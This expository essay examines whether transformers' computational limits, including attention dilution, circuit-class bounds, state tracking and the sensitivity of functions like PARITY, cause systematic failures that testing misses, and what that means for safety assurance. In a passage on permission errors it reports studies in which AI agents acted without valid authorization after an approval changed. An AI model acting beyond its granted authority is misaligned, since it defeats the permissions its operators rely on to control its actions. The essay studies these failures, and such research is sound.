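# Do the computational limits of transformers cause rare, systematic failures that testing misses?

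## What is the worry, and what must be true for it to hold?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts which symbol comes next. The design dates from 2017, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes it as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Theorists have since proved results about which functions transformers can and cannot compute. Experimenters have found that trained transformers also fail to learn many functions that they could in principle compute. Both findings matter to anyone who has to argue that an AI system is safe, because a model with such a gap might answer nearly every test question correctly and still fail every time on one particular kind of input.

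### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An input layer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds to it a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. From then on, the network holds one vector per position, and each layer updates all the vectors in parallel.

Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position j. This gives a score sⱼ, which the layer converts into a weight exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ). The weights are positive and add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted average of all the values, which is close to a lookup of a single token when one score far exceeds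 the others and a plain average over the whole sequence when all scores are equal. In models that generate text, a mask removes later positions from the average, so information flows only from left to right. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

Every layer has its own learned matrices, so designers fix the number of layers before training starts. A forward pass (one run from input to next-token prediction) therefore has the same number of sequential steps for a ten-word question as for a log of a hundred thousand tokens, though the log requires more parallel work. A person watching a shell game can take one mental step per swap, but a transformer has to locate the ball using the same number of layers whether there were ten swaps or ten thousand.

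After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The system picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Any text the model writes before its answer, called the chain of thought, therefore becomes input to later passes and gives the model more steps of computation. The impossibility results concern a single pass, and *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the theory, reports that these extra steps vastly increase the model's power.

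### Strings as test tasks

Most of the theory uses formal languages as test tasks. A formal language is a precisely defined set of strings, and the task is to decide whether a given string belongs to it. PARITY asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. MAJORITY asks whether more than half of the symbols are 1s. Dyck is the language of balanced parentheses, so (()()) belongs to it and )( does not. These tasks are useful as tests because the right answer is never in dispute, a program can generate examples of any length, and each task isolates one ability. PARITY requires tracking a bit that flips repeatedly, MAJORITY requires comparing totals across the whole input, and Dyck requires keeping track of nesting.

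Theorists insist on strings of unbounded length, even though every real system has a maximum. Strobl and colleagues give two reasons. With a fixed maximum, every language is finite, so the distinctions between easy and hard classes disappear and a large enough network could simply store a table of answers. Practical maximum lengths also keep growing. These reasons are fair, but for safety it matters that a theorem about all lengths guarantees an error only at some length, which may be far beyond anything a user will ever submit.

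### Expressivity, learnability and generalization on one task

PARITY separates three questions that discussions of transformers often run together.

Expressivity concerns which functions an architecture can compute under some setting of its parameters, whether or not training finds that setting. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that a simplified transformer whose attention selects exactly one position cannot compute PARITY. Ordinary attention, which averages over positions, is less restricted. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that one layer is still not enough, then constructed a four-layer transformer with ordinary attention that computes PARITY at every input length.

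Learnability concerns which expressible functions training finds in practice. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on PARITY. With eight-bit inputs and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training examples ranged from 49.7% to 59.1% across five runs, where guessing gives about 50%. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so a lookup table with 256 entries would have been enough to solve the task. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure to optimization, and no other explanation seems likely.

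Part of the difficulty comes from the function itself. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. For PARITY, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity over strings of length n is n, the highest possible value. A procedure that ignores just one bit does no better than chance on random strings, so partial solutions provide little training signal. MAJORITY is much less sensitive. On most strings no single flip changes the answer, and the average sensitivity grows only in proportion to the square root of n.

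Generalization concerns inputs outside the training examples, especially ones that are longer or differently composed. With some training set-ups, transformers learn to answer PARITY correctly on strings like those they trained on. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports that such models then do worse on differently distributed strings, and suggests a possible reason. The network may count the 1s and convert the count to even or odd, so it struggles when a string has a count that was rare in training. This would be a shortcut solution, a learned procedure that gives right answers on the training distribution but does not implement the intended rule.

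Small transformers trained by Altabaa and colleagues learned MAJORITY from inputs of size 8 to 32, and some still computed it correctly at size 256. Models handled parentheses nested at most four deep well when training covered the full range of lengths, but those trained on short strings generalized poorly to longer ones. These distinctions also affect the remedy, because better training data may fix a failure to generalize but can't make a model compute a function that its architecture can't represent.

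### An illustration: a permission that comes and goes

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that is allowed to change customer records only while a permission is active. Administrators grant and withdraw the permission many times, and each change adds a line to a long log, which the agent receives as input. Before changing a record, the agent must work out whether the permission is active at the end of the log.

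How hard this is depends on how the administrators write the log. If each line reads "granted" or "withdrawn", only the latest line counts, and an attention step that puts nearly all its weight on that line is enough. A transformer can represent that lookup, though training may still fail to make it reliable over fifty thousand lines. If each line records only that somebody pressed a switch, the agent has to solve PARITY. If suspensions can nest, so that each needs its own release, the task resembles checking balanced parentheses. If lines record that two accounts have exchanged roles, the agent has to track state through a long series of swaps. With five or more accounts, most theorists believe a transformer can't do this in a single pass at every length. The agent's instruction would be the same in all four cases, so a tester who tried only the "granted" or "withdrawn" log would learn little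 about the others.

### The chain of claims

The worry that computational limits cause rare, systematic failures which tests miss is a chain of five claims:

1. Some functions are out of a transformer's reach in a single forward pass.
2. Training settles on an approximation that is right on most training inputs.
3. The approximation fails on inputs with a particular structure, and not here and there at random.
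4. Such inputs seldom turn up in tests.
5. They do turn up in use, and some of the resulting errors do harm.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. Impossibility proofs depend on their assumptions, as the history of PARITY shows, and several of the strongest rest on unproved conjectures about circuit classes, which theorists use to measure what shallow parallel computation can do. The rest of the chain, from the approximation onwards, may also follow without such a proof if training fails to find a function that the architecture could represent. An impossibility proof would show that no amount of further training can remove the error.

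The worry also requires training to produce an approximation that works well enough for its errors to escape testing. Training may instead find the real rule, as it seems to have done for MAJORITY, or fail so badly that testing would easily reveal it. A model that does no better than guessing on PARITY has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of answering twelve questions correctly. The PARITY result of Altabaa and colleagues is therefore strong evidence of a learning failure, but not of one that testing would miss.

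If errors were random, we could ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Repetition doesn't correct a systematic failure, which recurs on every input with the structure that triggers it. The failure also recurs in every copy of the model, because the copies share their parameters.

Random tests can miss failures on structured inputs. Suppose a model has learned to count the 1s in strings of 100 bits but miscounts when there are 80 or more. If a tester draws each bit by coin toss, about 96% of the strings will have between 40 and 60 ones, and roughly six in ten billion will have 80 or more. No practical number of random strings would expose the fault, but a tester who suspected it could type such a string in a minute. How rare the failing inputs are therefore depends on how testers choose them, which is a separate issue from the general limits of sampling.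 As Barez and colleagues point out about behavioural evaluation, which judges a model only by its outputs, two models that behave identically on a test can rely on very different internal procedures, one of them a brittle shortcut.

Whether the inputs occur in use is an empirical question, and their probability under coin tosses is a poor guide to the answer. A structure that hardly ever appears in a test set may appear daily in one company's logs because of a quirk in its software, or it may never appear anywhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, treats the general problem as open. Its *Learning Theory* agenda lists a shift in inputs and an adversary's worst-case prompt among the reasons a model that did well in training may act unsafely elsewhere. Its *Probabilistic Methods* agenda includes the question of how to detect risks too rare to observe directly.

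As for harm, agents already make mistakes about permissions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, an approval did not cover what the agent did, and in the other five, it remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. The paper also tested five models on tasks whose instructions stated the authorization rule. When an approval or a fact behind it changed and the agent received no signal, all five mostly finished the job without authority, even where a simple query would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all such acts by three of the models and fewer by the other two. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, found that only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with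 authority. These cases make the last claim in the chain plausible for permissions. They do not support the earlier claims, because the approvals either did not cover the act or were out of date. Neither fault points to a function that a transformer cannot compute or fails to learn; for example, an agent that can follow a log perfectly will still err if it never receives the entry that records a change.

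### The link to safety assurance

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) connect computational limits to safety assurance in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a research agenda of 18 challenges and more than 200 open questions. They use "assurance" to mean any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, and say that good assurance requires inferring what a model can do in general from its behaviour in a limited number of tests.

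They argue that this inference is shaky because a model and a person with the same average score may have different strengths and weaknesses. In their example, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 did markedly worse on a counting task when the correct answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100. A person who can count to 100 can also count to 83, so an examiner would not think to check 83 separately. Benchmarks add to the problem because they report averages, which reveal little about particular cases.

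One of their proposals is to state a capability together with its domain, written f|_A ≈ g, which means that on the set of inputs A, the model f behaves approximately like the intended function g. In the permission example, g gives the true status of the permission, and A might be all logs of up to fifty thousand lines. A benchmark tests some of the inputs in A, but the company needs to know how the model behaves on all of them, and for a rule about authority even approximate agreement may be too weak.

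Anwar and colleagues report that a transformer cannot solve even fairly simple problems in a single pass, such as simulating automata (machines that update a state symbol by symbol) or deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. This claim is too broad, because a transformer can compute PARITY, which is a task for a two-state automaton. The negative result covers harder automata and assumes the conjectures about circuits. Anwar and colleagues also note that intermediate steps lift many of the limits, and that "expressibility does *not* imply learnability".

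Anwar and colleagues hoped that a better theory of the limits would help assurance by showing which capabilities a model can have. A proof that a model cannot do something dangerous would be welcome. But the worry about permissions is that a model may lack a capability that safe behaviour requires. Anwar and colleagues allow for such cases, because they list recognizing uncertainty and inferring what people intend among the abilities that safety and alignment need, but they do not connect this to the computational limits.

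They left open how to prove that a model lacks a capability without trying every input, and how to tell a lack of ability from a failure to use it. In theory, they asked what transformers can compute with intermediate steps, which algorithms they can learn, and whether some programming language can express exactly what transformers can compute. They mentioned a conjecture that transformers learn the shortest program that agrees with the training data, when programs are written in a small language designed for the purpose. C-RASP, a related language based on counting, has since become a main tool for predicting which learned rules carry over to longer inputs. They did not ask in either discussion how often inputs that a transformer can't handle in a single pass come up in use.

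## What can a transformer not compute in a single pass?

Because attention weights are positive and add up to 1, each irrelevant token takes a little weight from the relevant one. Suppose a target token leads all the others by Δ in attention score, and the other n − 1 tokens tie. The target then receives the weight

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1).

In attention dilution, the target's share of the weight falls as n grows. For Δ = 10, e^Δ is about 22,026, so the target gets 0.96 of the weight when n is 1,000, 0.31 when n is 50,000 and 0.02 when n is 1,000,000.

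The target needs a lead of ln(n − 1) to keep half the weight, which is 6.9 at a thousand tokens and 13.8 at a million. The required lead grows slowly, but a trained model may be unable to produce it. The matrices that produce queries and keys do not change with the length of the input. If the queries and keys stay within a fixed size, the lead has a maximum, and enough extra tokens will push the target's weight below half.

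Information can survive an attention weight of 0.02. If the values of the other tokens nearly cancel, later layers can amplify what remains. But a fixed number of layers can amplify a signal only by a limited amount, and rounding erases signals that are too small. The permission log in which each line reads "granted" or "withdrawn" can therefore also become unreliable as it grows. If thousands of unrelated entries follow the last change of permission, the agent has to pick out one line from among them.

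### Changing one symbol in a long input

Michael Hahn's 2020 paper also used dilution to derive a limit on ordinary attention. If every attention score lies between −B and B, however long the input, then no token in an input of length n can receive more than e^(2B)/n of the weight. Flipping one bit of the input may change the vector at that position a lot, but in the first layer the other positions give it a weight of order 1/n, so they change by order 1/n. In the second layer, each of them again gives the flipped position a weight of order 1/n, and also averages the changes at the other positions, which are of order 1/n. The total change is still of order 1/n, with a larger constant, and the same reasoning works for any fixed number of layers. If the network reads its answer from an end marker, the answer also changes by order 1/n.

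Flipping any bit of a string reverses the correct answer to PARITY. But as the string's length n grows, the network's outputs for an even string and its odd neighbours get closer, with no fixed gap between them. Sharper attention can fix this problem for a lookup, which depends on one token, but it cannot for PARITY, because all n tokens matter equally.

The argument does not rule out a network that gives the right answer by a margin that shrinks as the input gets longer, or one in which some internal quantity, such as the vectors that encode position, grows with input length. The four-layer construction for PARITY by Kozachinskiy and colleagues must have at least one of these properties.

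Hahn's bound applies to networks in which every position attends to the whole input. In models that generate text, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the first few positions average over only a few tokens, and changing the first token can alter them substantially. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved a version for this case in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. For any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ, which depends on the model but not on the length of the prompt, such that changing at most a fraction δ of the tokens while keeping the last token the same moves the output probabilities by at most ε. The theorem assumes that the vectors encoding position are bounded, which Pasten and colleagues say is true of most modern language models.

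One consequence is that no transformer of this kind can learn to continue both an endless run of 0s and the sequence 1010010001…, in which each gap is one 0 longer than the last, if it must be right by a fixed margin on all sufficiently long prefixes. The share of positions at which the two sequences differ tends to zero, so the model eventually treats them alike. A single such transformer can learn any finite set of repeating sequences, but not every repeating sequence.

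Pasten and colleagues also gave several language models a string of 190 zeros, changed some of the symbols at random and checked whether the predicted next symbol changed. It never did when one symbol was changed, and for nearly every model it stayed the same in all 100 trials even when nine were. This agrees with the theorem, but 0 is a sensible guess after a string of almost all zeros, so the test does not show an error. A variant of the experiment, which scaled attention scores with the logarithm of the input's length, is more informative. The models became markedly more sensitive to changes, as the dilution formula would suggest.

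### Transformers as shallow circuits

Dilution depends on how sharply attention can focus. The other main source of limits is depth, which theorists study by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from the bits on its incoming wires. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, or roughly the number of steps that must happen one after another. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length n, and study how their size and depth grow with n. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), this measure suits transformers better than the older classification of languages by their grammars, because transformers compute in parallel and to a fixed depth.

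The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may read any number of wires. Theorists proved in the 1980s that PARITY is not in AC0, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked version of Johan Håstad's proof.

TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These make PARITY easy to compute. Adding constant inputs to a majority gate lets it test whether a string has at least k ones, for any k. A string has exactly k ones if it passes the test for k and fails the test for k + 1. One OR gate over the odd values of k then computes PARITY. The circuit's depth stays constant as n grows, although it needs more gates.

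Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers belong in TC0 if their numbers have a precision of order log n bits. That precision is about what it takes to write down a position in the input or a count of up to n. The containment follows from what a layer does:

- Operations on a few numbers, such as multiplying two of them or taking an exponential, involve only order log n bits. A truth table for c·log₂ n bits has n^c rows, so a circuit of polynomial size and constant depth can store it.
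- Attention also has to add up n numbers. Majority gates can do this in constant depth, because they can count.
- The number of layers is fixed, so stacking the circuits for all the layers still gives constant depth.

The result holds for any setting of the parameters, but only for a single pass.

A transformer's complexity class depends on its numerical precision. Altabaa and colleagues list a 2025 result by London and Kanade that transformers lie within AC0 if they use a constant number of bits of precision and round every arithmetic operation. Such transformers cannot compute PARITY at every input length. Real models fit neither description exactly. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, fewer than the positions in a million-token input, but hardware often keeps more bits while it adds.

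TC0 is also only an upper bound. Merrill and Sabharwal think it contains problems that the transformers they study can't solve. They attribute the bound to how much of a transformer's work happens in parallel, which is also what makes transformers quick to train on large clusters of chips. They expect similar limits for any architecture that can be scaled up through the same degree of parallelism.

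### Following five objects through a list of swaps

State tracking is the standard example of a task outside the boundary. If we start with five objects in a row, A B C D E, and swap the objects in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, we get B C A D E. Reversing the order of the swaps gives C A B D E. Because the order matters, a network cannot solve the task by counting how often each swap occurs, though counting presses is enough to track a switch.

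Five objects have only 120 possible arrangements, and any two successive updates are equivalent to a single rearrangement, so a network can process the updates quickly in parallel. It combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand updates take ten rounds and a million take twenty. For n updates, the number of rounds grows as log n, which puts the problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve in depth of order log n when each gate reads at most two wires.

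Tracking five objects is also among the hardest problems in NC1. David Barrington proved this in *Bounded-Width Polynomial-Size Branching Programs Recognize Exactly Those Languages in NC1* (1989), by showing how to write any NC1 computation as a list of rearrangements of five objects. The central step computes x AND y using two rearrangements. The first, α, moves objects around the places in the order 1→2→3→4→5→1, and the second, β, moves them in the order 1→3→5→4→2→1. The computation is a list of four updates: α if x is 1, β if y is 1, the reverse of α if x is 1, and the reverse of β if y is 1. When a bit is 0, its updates leave the row unchanged.

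If x is 0, only β and its reverse remain, and they cancel. If y is 0, α and its reverse cancel. If both bits are 1, the four updates together move the objects in the cycle 1→3→2→5→4→1. The row therefore returns to its original order unless x and y are both 1.

The result is again a cycle through all five places, so after a relabelling we can use it as the α or β of a larger formula. To compute NOT, we append one more cycle. Each level of AND gates at most quadruples the list's length, apart from the few extra cycles, so a circuit of depth O(log n) becomes a list of polynomial length. Each cycle is equivalent to four swaps, so the proof also covers logs that record only swaps, such as the one in which accounts exchange roles. The construction fails with four or fewer objects, because repeated nesting eventually yields only the rearrangement that changes nothing. TC0 circuits can track the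 objects in that case.

Theorists therefore call tracking five objects NC1-complete. If a transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal studied could do it at every length, TC0 circuits could do it too. They could then solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Few theorists believe that, since it would mean that any computation of logarithmic depth could be done in a constant number of steps using only polynomially many more gates.

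### Has anyone proved that TC0 and NC1 differ?

As of early December 2026, whether TC0 and NC1 are different classes still appears to be an open question. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of research problems, listed it as open in August and described how weak the known lower bounds are. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a circuit of depth d, built from gates that generalize majority, needs n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute PARITY, with c about 2.41. At depth ten the exponent is only 1.00015. Separating the classes would require proving that, at every constant depth, some function in NC1 needs more wires than any fixed power of n.

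The gap may be smaller than it looks. According to *TC0 wires*, Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same form would be enough to close it, if someone could prove the bound for an NC1-complete function and for every c above 1. But TC0 circuits can compute functions whose outputs cryptographers believe no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. A broad family of proof methods would supply such a test if it succeeded against TC0, so a successful proof has to avoid those methods.

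AI systems have settled many questions in complexity theory in recent months, but whether TC0 equals NC1 appears to be still open. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results as of October 7, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture but no separation of TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns circuits that add and multiply. The theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, that the proof does not supply a technique for separating traditional classes such as TC0 and NC1.

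Progress on ordinary circuits has been more modest. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) gives a problem that requires slightly more than a linear number of gates at any circuit depth. Nag (2026) proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* that a certain problem needs nearly n³ wires, but only in circuits of depth two. Aaronson (2026) expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Such a proof would not by itself settle whether TC0 equals NC1, though its methods might help.

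The conjecture could also be false. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about how long it takes to solve logical formulas. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the argument that transformers cannot track five objects would fail. Deployed models would not get any better at the task, because their parameters would be unchanged.

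### Limits that do not depend on the conjecture

A transformer cannot solve some problems in a single pass, whether or not TC0 equals NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuits are regular enough for a program with memory of order log n to simulate them. By a classical theorem, programs with polynomial memory can solve problems that programs with logarithmic memory cannot. One such problem is deciding whether a logical formula is true when "for every" and "there exists" can alternate in it any number of times. This limit is unconditional, but the problem is so hard that nobody would expect any system to solve it quickly.

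Function composition is closer to what people ask of language models. Suppose a prompt lists each employee's manager and each manager's office, then asks for the office of Ann's manager. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) showed in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that a single attention layer cannot answer every such question once the lists are long enough. Their proof uses communication complexity, which measures how many bits must pass between the holders of different parts of an input.

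In a one-layer network, the query at the final position depends only on the question, because no information from either list has reached that position yet. Each attention head returns a weighted average, which is one sum over all the tokens divided by another. The office list contributes d numbers to the numerator, where d is the size of the vector the head returns, and one number to the denominator. With H heads and p bits per number, the final position receives at most H(d + 1)p bits about the offices.

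These bits do not depend on who Ann's manager is, because with one layer no office token contains any information from the other list. They must therefore allow the right answer for every possible manager, so they must encode the whole office list, which takes n log₂ n bits. For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit is about 198,000 bits, enough for about 14,300 offices. With more offices than that, the layer must get some questions wrong.

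A second layer removes the difficulty, because the first layer can look up the manager and the second can look up the office. In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the lower bound to deeper networks. They proved that a text-generating transformer with L layers needs vectors whose size grows as a power of n to compose L functions in sequence, whereas one with L + 1 layers can do this with exponentially smaller vectors. Their theorem does not depend on any conjecture about circuits. However, the power of n depends on L, so the theorem shows that each fixed depth has a limit but does not usefully estimate the input length at which a model with dozens of layers would reach it.

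In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) call a sequence accessible if some prompt makes the model produce it. They proved that the maximum length of accessible sequences grows only linearly with prompt length, and that beyond a threshold the accessible share of all sequences falls exponentially. They also derived an upper bound on the rate of that linear growth, which was within a factor of ten of what models achieved in experiments across architectures and sizes. *The Expressivity Limits of Transformers*, on the same conference's website, reports the same three results in nearly the same words, seems to be an earlier or alternative title for this work, and lists the tested models as Pythia, Llama and Qwen.

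For prompts of ordinary text, simple counting explains part of this. If a vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^m prompts of length m. A model that always picks the most probable token gives one output per prompt, so it can produce at most V^m of the V^k sequences of length k. When k exceeds m, the model cannot produce most of these sequences, and the same is true of any deterministic program. The theorem adds a numerical prediction based on a few characteristics of the architecture.

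A model that can copy every text of a given length must have every such text accessible, so the predicted limit on accessible length also limits reliable copying. Meyer and colleagues say this explains failures that other researchers had observed on copying tasks. Unlike the limits that come from fixed depth, theirs hold even with unlimited context and computing time. But nearly all sequences of a given length are meaningless, so even if only a tiny share are accessible, users may never need any of the others.

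### What limits at unbounded length imply for real models

A serious objection is that theorems about inputs of unbounded length may be irrelevant to a model that never receives more than a million tokens, since a large enough transformer could store the answer to every input up to that length.

A "large enough" network may be too large to exist. A table covering every 100-bit string has about 10³⁰ entries. The useful part of the theory is therefore how fast a network must grow with its input. For state tracking, the required size depends heavily on the network's depth. Suppose a network tracks a row of five objects through 1,024 updates, combining the updates over several rounds. In each round, it divides the list into blocks and looks up the combined effect of each block in a table with one entry for every possible block.

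| Rounds | Updates per block | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 10²¹²⁹ |
| 2 | 32 | about 10⁶⁶ |
| 5 | 4 | about 207 million |
| 10 | 2 | 14,400 |

Cleverer methods can use less, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, no method with a fixed number of rounds keeps the size polynomial in n. Depth can grow much more slowly. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows as log n can recognize every regular language, which includes tracking any fixed number of objects. It can also decide whether a path connects two points in a network. The paper also finds that adding depth is more efficient for these tasks than adding width. In its experiments, the depths needed to train models successfully on regular languages were close to those the theory predicts.

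The objection is partly right, because the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with the number of updates. In a text-generating transformer, each position can combine its own update with the one before it, then with the preceding block of two, then with the preceding block of four, and so on. Twenty rounds cover a million updates, so twenty layers are enough if each round takes one layer, and forty if each takes two. A commenter on Computational Complexity (2025) noted that the big laboratories no longer publish exact layer counts, and the reply was that even a "shallow" network has hundreds of layers. A network that deep could in principle follow five objects through any log that fits into its context, so the TC0 theorem does not explain any errors it makes on such logs.

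The bounds from dilution are also loose at practical lengths. If attention scores can differ by up to 10, one token's weight in an input of n tokens is at most 22,026/n, which excludes nothing until the input is longer than 22,026 tokens. The constants multiply from layer to layer, so with two such layers the bound may exclude nothing up to hundreds of millions of tokens. Pasten and colleagues measured insensitivity on strings of 190 symbols. The theorem doesn't rule out stronger reactions at that length, so the insensitivity must come mainly from what the models learned.

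The objection is weaker for tasks that have no known shallow method. For example, nobody knows how to find the result of running an arbitrary program for n steps in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with n, and most theorists expect that it is impossible. For such tasks, a few thousand steps could be more than any model of realistic size can do in a single pass. That expectation again rests on an unproved conjecture, and the theorems don't give the exact length at which a particular model would fail.

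Experiments have found failures at state tracking even in networks with ample depth. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports training transformers with two and six layers to track rearrangements of five objects. On lists of 40 updates, a length within the training range, none was exactly right more than 14.4% of the time. Combining 40 updates in pairs takes six rounds, so two layers may be too few, but six could be enough. A third network, which ran the same layers repeatedly, did no better. It was still not exact when it ran them once per update, which gives ample depth.

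## Does training find the solutions a transformer could represent?

The six-layer networks in *The Lagrangian Brain* had enough depth to combine 40 rearrangements in pairs, but training did not make them reliable. PARITY is a clearer example, because researchers have written down weights that solve it and can examine why training doesn't find them.

### A solution that training misses

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer by hand that computes PARITY at any length. For a string with n positions and k ones, the first layer computes k/n by attending equally to all positions. The vector for position i includes i/n, so the feed-forward network can compare the two numbers and mark the position where i = k. The second layer has two attention heads, which run in parallel. One gives more weight to odd positions and the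 other to even positions, so the sign of the difference between their weights on the marked position shows whether k is odd.

This network made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Chiang and Cholak then trained a transformer with the same number of layers and heads and the same position vectors, but it did not learn PARITY. They tried many other settings without success.

One weight shows why the solution is hard to find. It scales the count and should equal 1. If a string has 500 ones and the weight is 1.001, the mark falls halfway between positions 500 and 501, so the odd and even signals roughly cancel. At 1.002, the mark falls on position 501 and the answer is wrong. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. When Chiang and Cholak varied this one weight, the error rose and fell so rapidly that its slope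 gave almost no indication of where the correct value was.

### Why sensitive functions need precise weights

Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that on long enough inputs every transformer that computes PARITY is similarly fragile, which is a reason to doubt that another set of weights would be easier for training to reach. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over inputs.

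Take the string 11010. Flipping any of its three 1s leaves only two and reverses the majority, while flipping either 0 changes nothing, so MAJORITY has sensitivity 3 there. PARITY has sensitivity 5. The 32 strings of five bits divide up as follows:

| Number of 1s | Strings | Sensitivity of MAJORITY | Sensitivity of PARITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 or 3 | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 or 5 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

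On 5-bit inputs, the average sensitivity of MAJORITY is 20 × 3 / 32, or about 1.9, compared with 5 for PARITY. On 101-bit inputs, the average is about 8 for MAJORITY and 101 for PARITY.

The theorem connects changes in the input to changes in the parameters. Let T(θ, x) be the output of a network with parameters θ on string x, where +1 and −1 stand for the two answers. Add a random vector Δ of small fixed length to the parameters. The sharpness of the solution is the average of

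(T(θ + Δ, x) − T(θ, x))²

over all strings and all directions of Δ. Hahn and Rofin proved that for long inputs the sharpness is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that becomes tiny when the network's vectors are wide. However small the change to the parameters, the bound applies once the inputs are long enough. For PARITY it is close to 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0, midway between the two answers. For MAJORITY the ratio tends to zero, so the theorem implies no such fragility.

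The reason is layer normalization, which rescales each vector so that its entries have a standard spread. Attention dilution reduces the influence of each bit in an input of length n to order 1/n, so a network that computes PARITY has to amplify it. It can do this with large weights or by normalizing vectors whose entries are almost equal, since dividing by a tiny spread magnifies the remaining differences. A small random change to the parameters usually makes the entries less equal, which removes much of the amplification, and the network then hardly responds to changes in a single bit.

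To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured the sharpness of those that fitted the function. Sharpness rose by about 0.05 per extra bit for PARITY and 0.0018 for MAJORITY. In training on 25-bit PARITY, it jumped just as the error fell to zero, as expected if the solution sits in a steep, narrow valley in the loss landscape. When the transformer wrote out intermediate steps, sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

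In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the table of a random ten-bit function and used them to fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and networks trained to fit them had lower sharpness. So where the training data don't determine the answer, training favours functions whose output is affected by fewer single changes to the input. Hahn and Rofin note that this bias may not always help on real data. It is bad for learning a rule in which one line of a log can reverse the answer.

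The theorem covers only yes-or-no functions of bits, although *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites similar findings for other functions, where lower sensitivity went with flatter minima and better robustness. The theorem also assumes that every position can attend to the whole input, and it describes the error surface, not the path training takes across it. Sharpness alone cannot explain why Altabaa and colleagues' models failed on eight-bit PARITY, since Hahn and Rofin's smaller networks fitted PARITY at lengths up to 30, so other details of the training set-up must have mattered.

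### How much of parameter space computes a function

Average sensitivity gives no warning about some functions. FIRST, which simply returns the first bit of a string, has an average sensitivity of only 1, but there is no string on which every flip is harmless. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, therefore studied how sensitivity is distributed over strings. They proved that a transformer with random parameters almost surely has at least

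N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the size of its vectors and L the number of layers. PARITY and FIRST have no such strings. The parameter settings that compute either function at all lengths by a fixed margin therefore have zero total volume. About 84% of 101-bit strings have sensitivity zero under MAJORITY, and the theorem does not exclude it.

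Kövér and colleagues overstate their result when they call PARITY and FIRST "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs. Their proof concerns random parameters, such as those at the start of training, and they extend it to trained networks by analogy with Bayesian inference. In their experiments on 100-bit strings, every model trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned its task perfectly, while those trained on PARITY failed.

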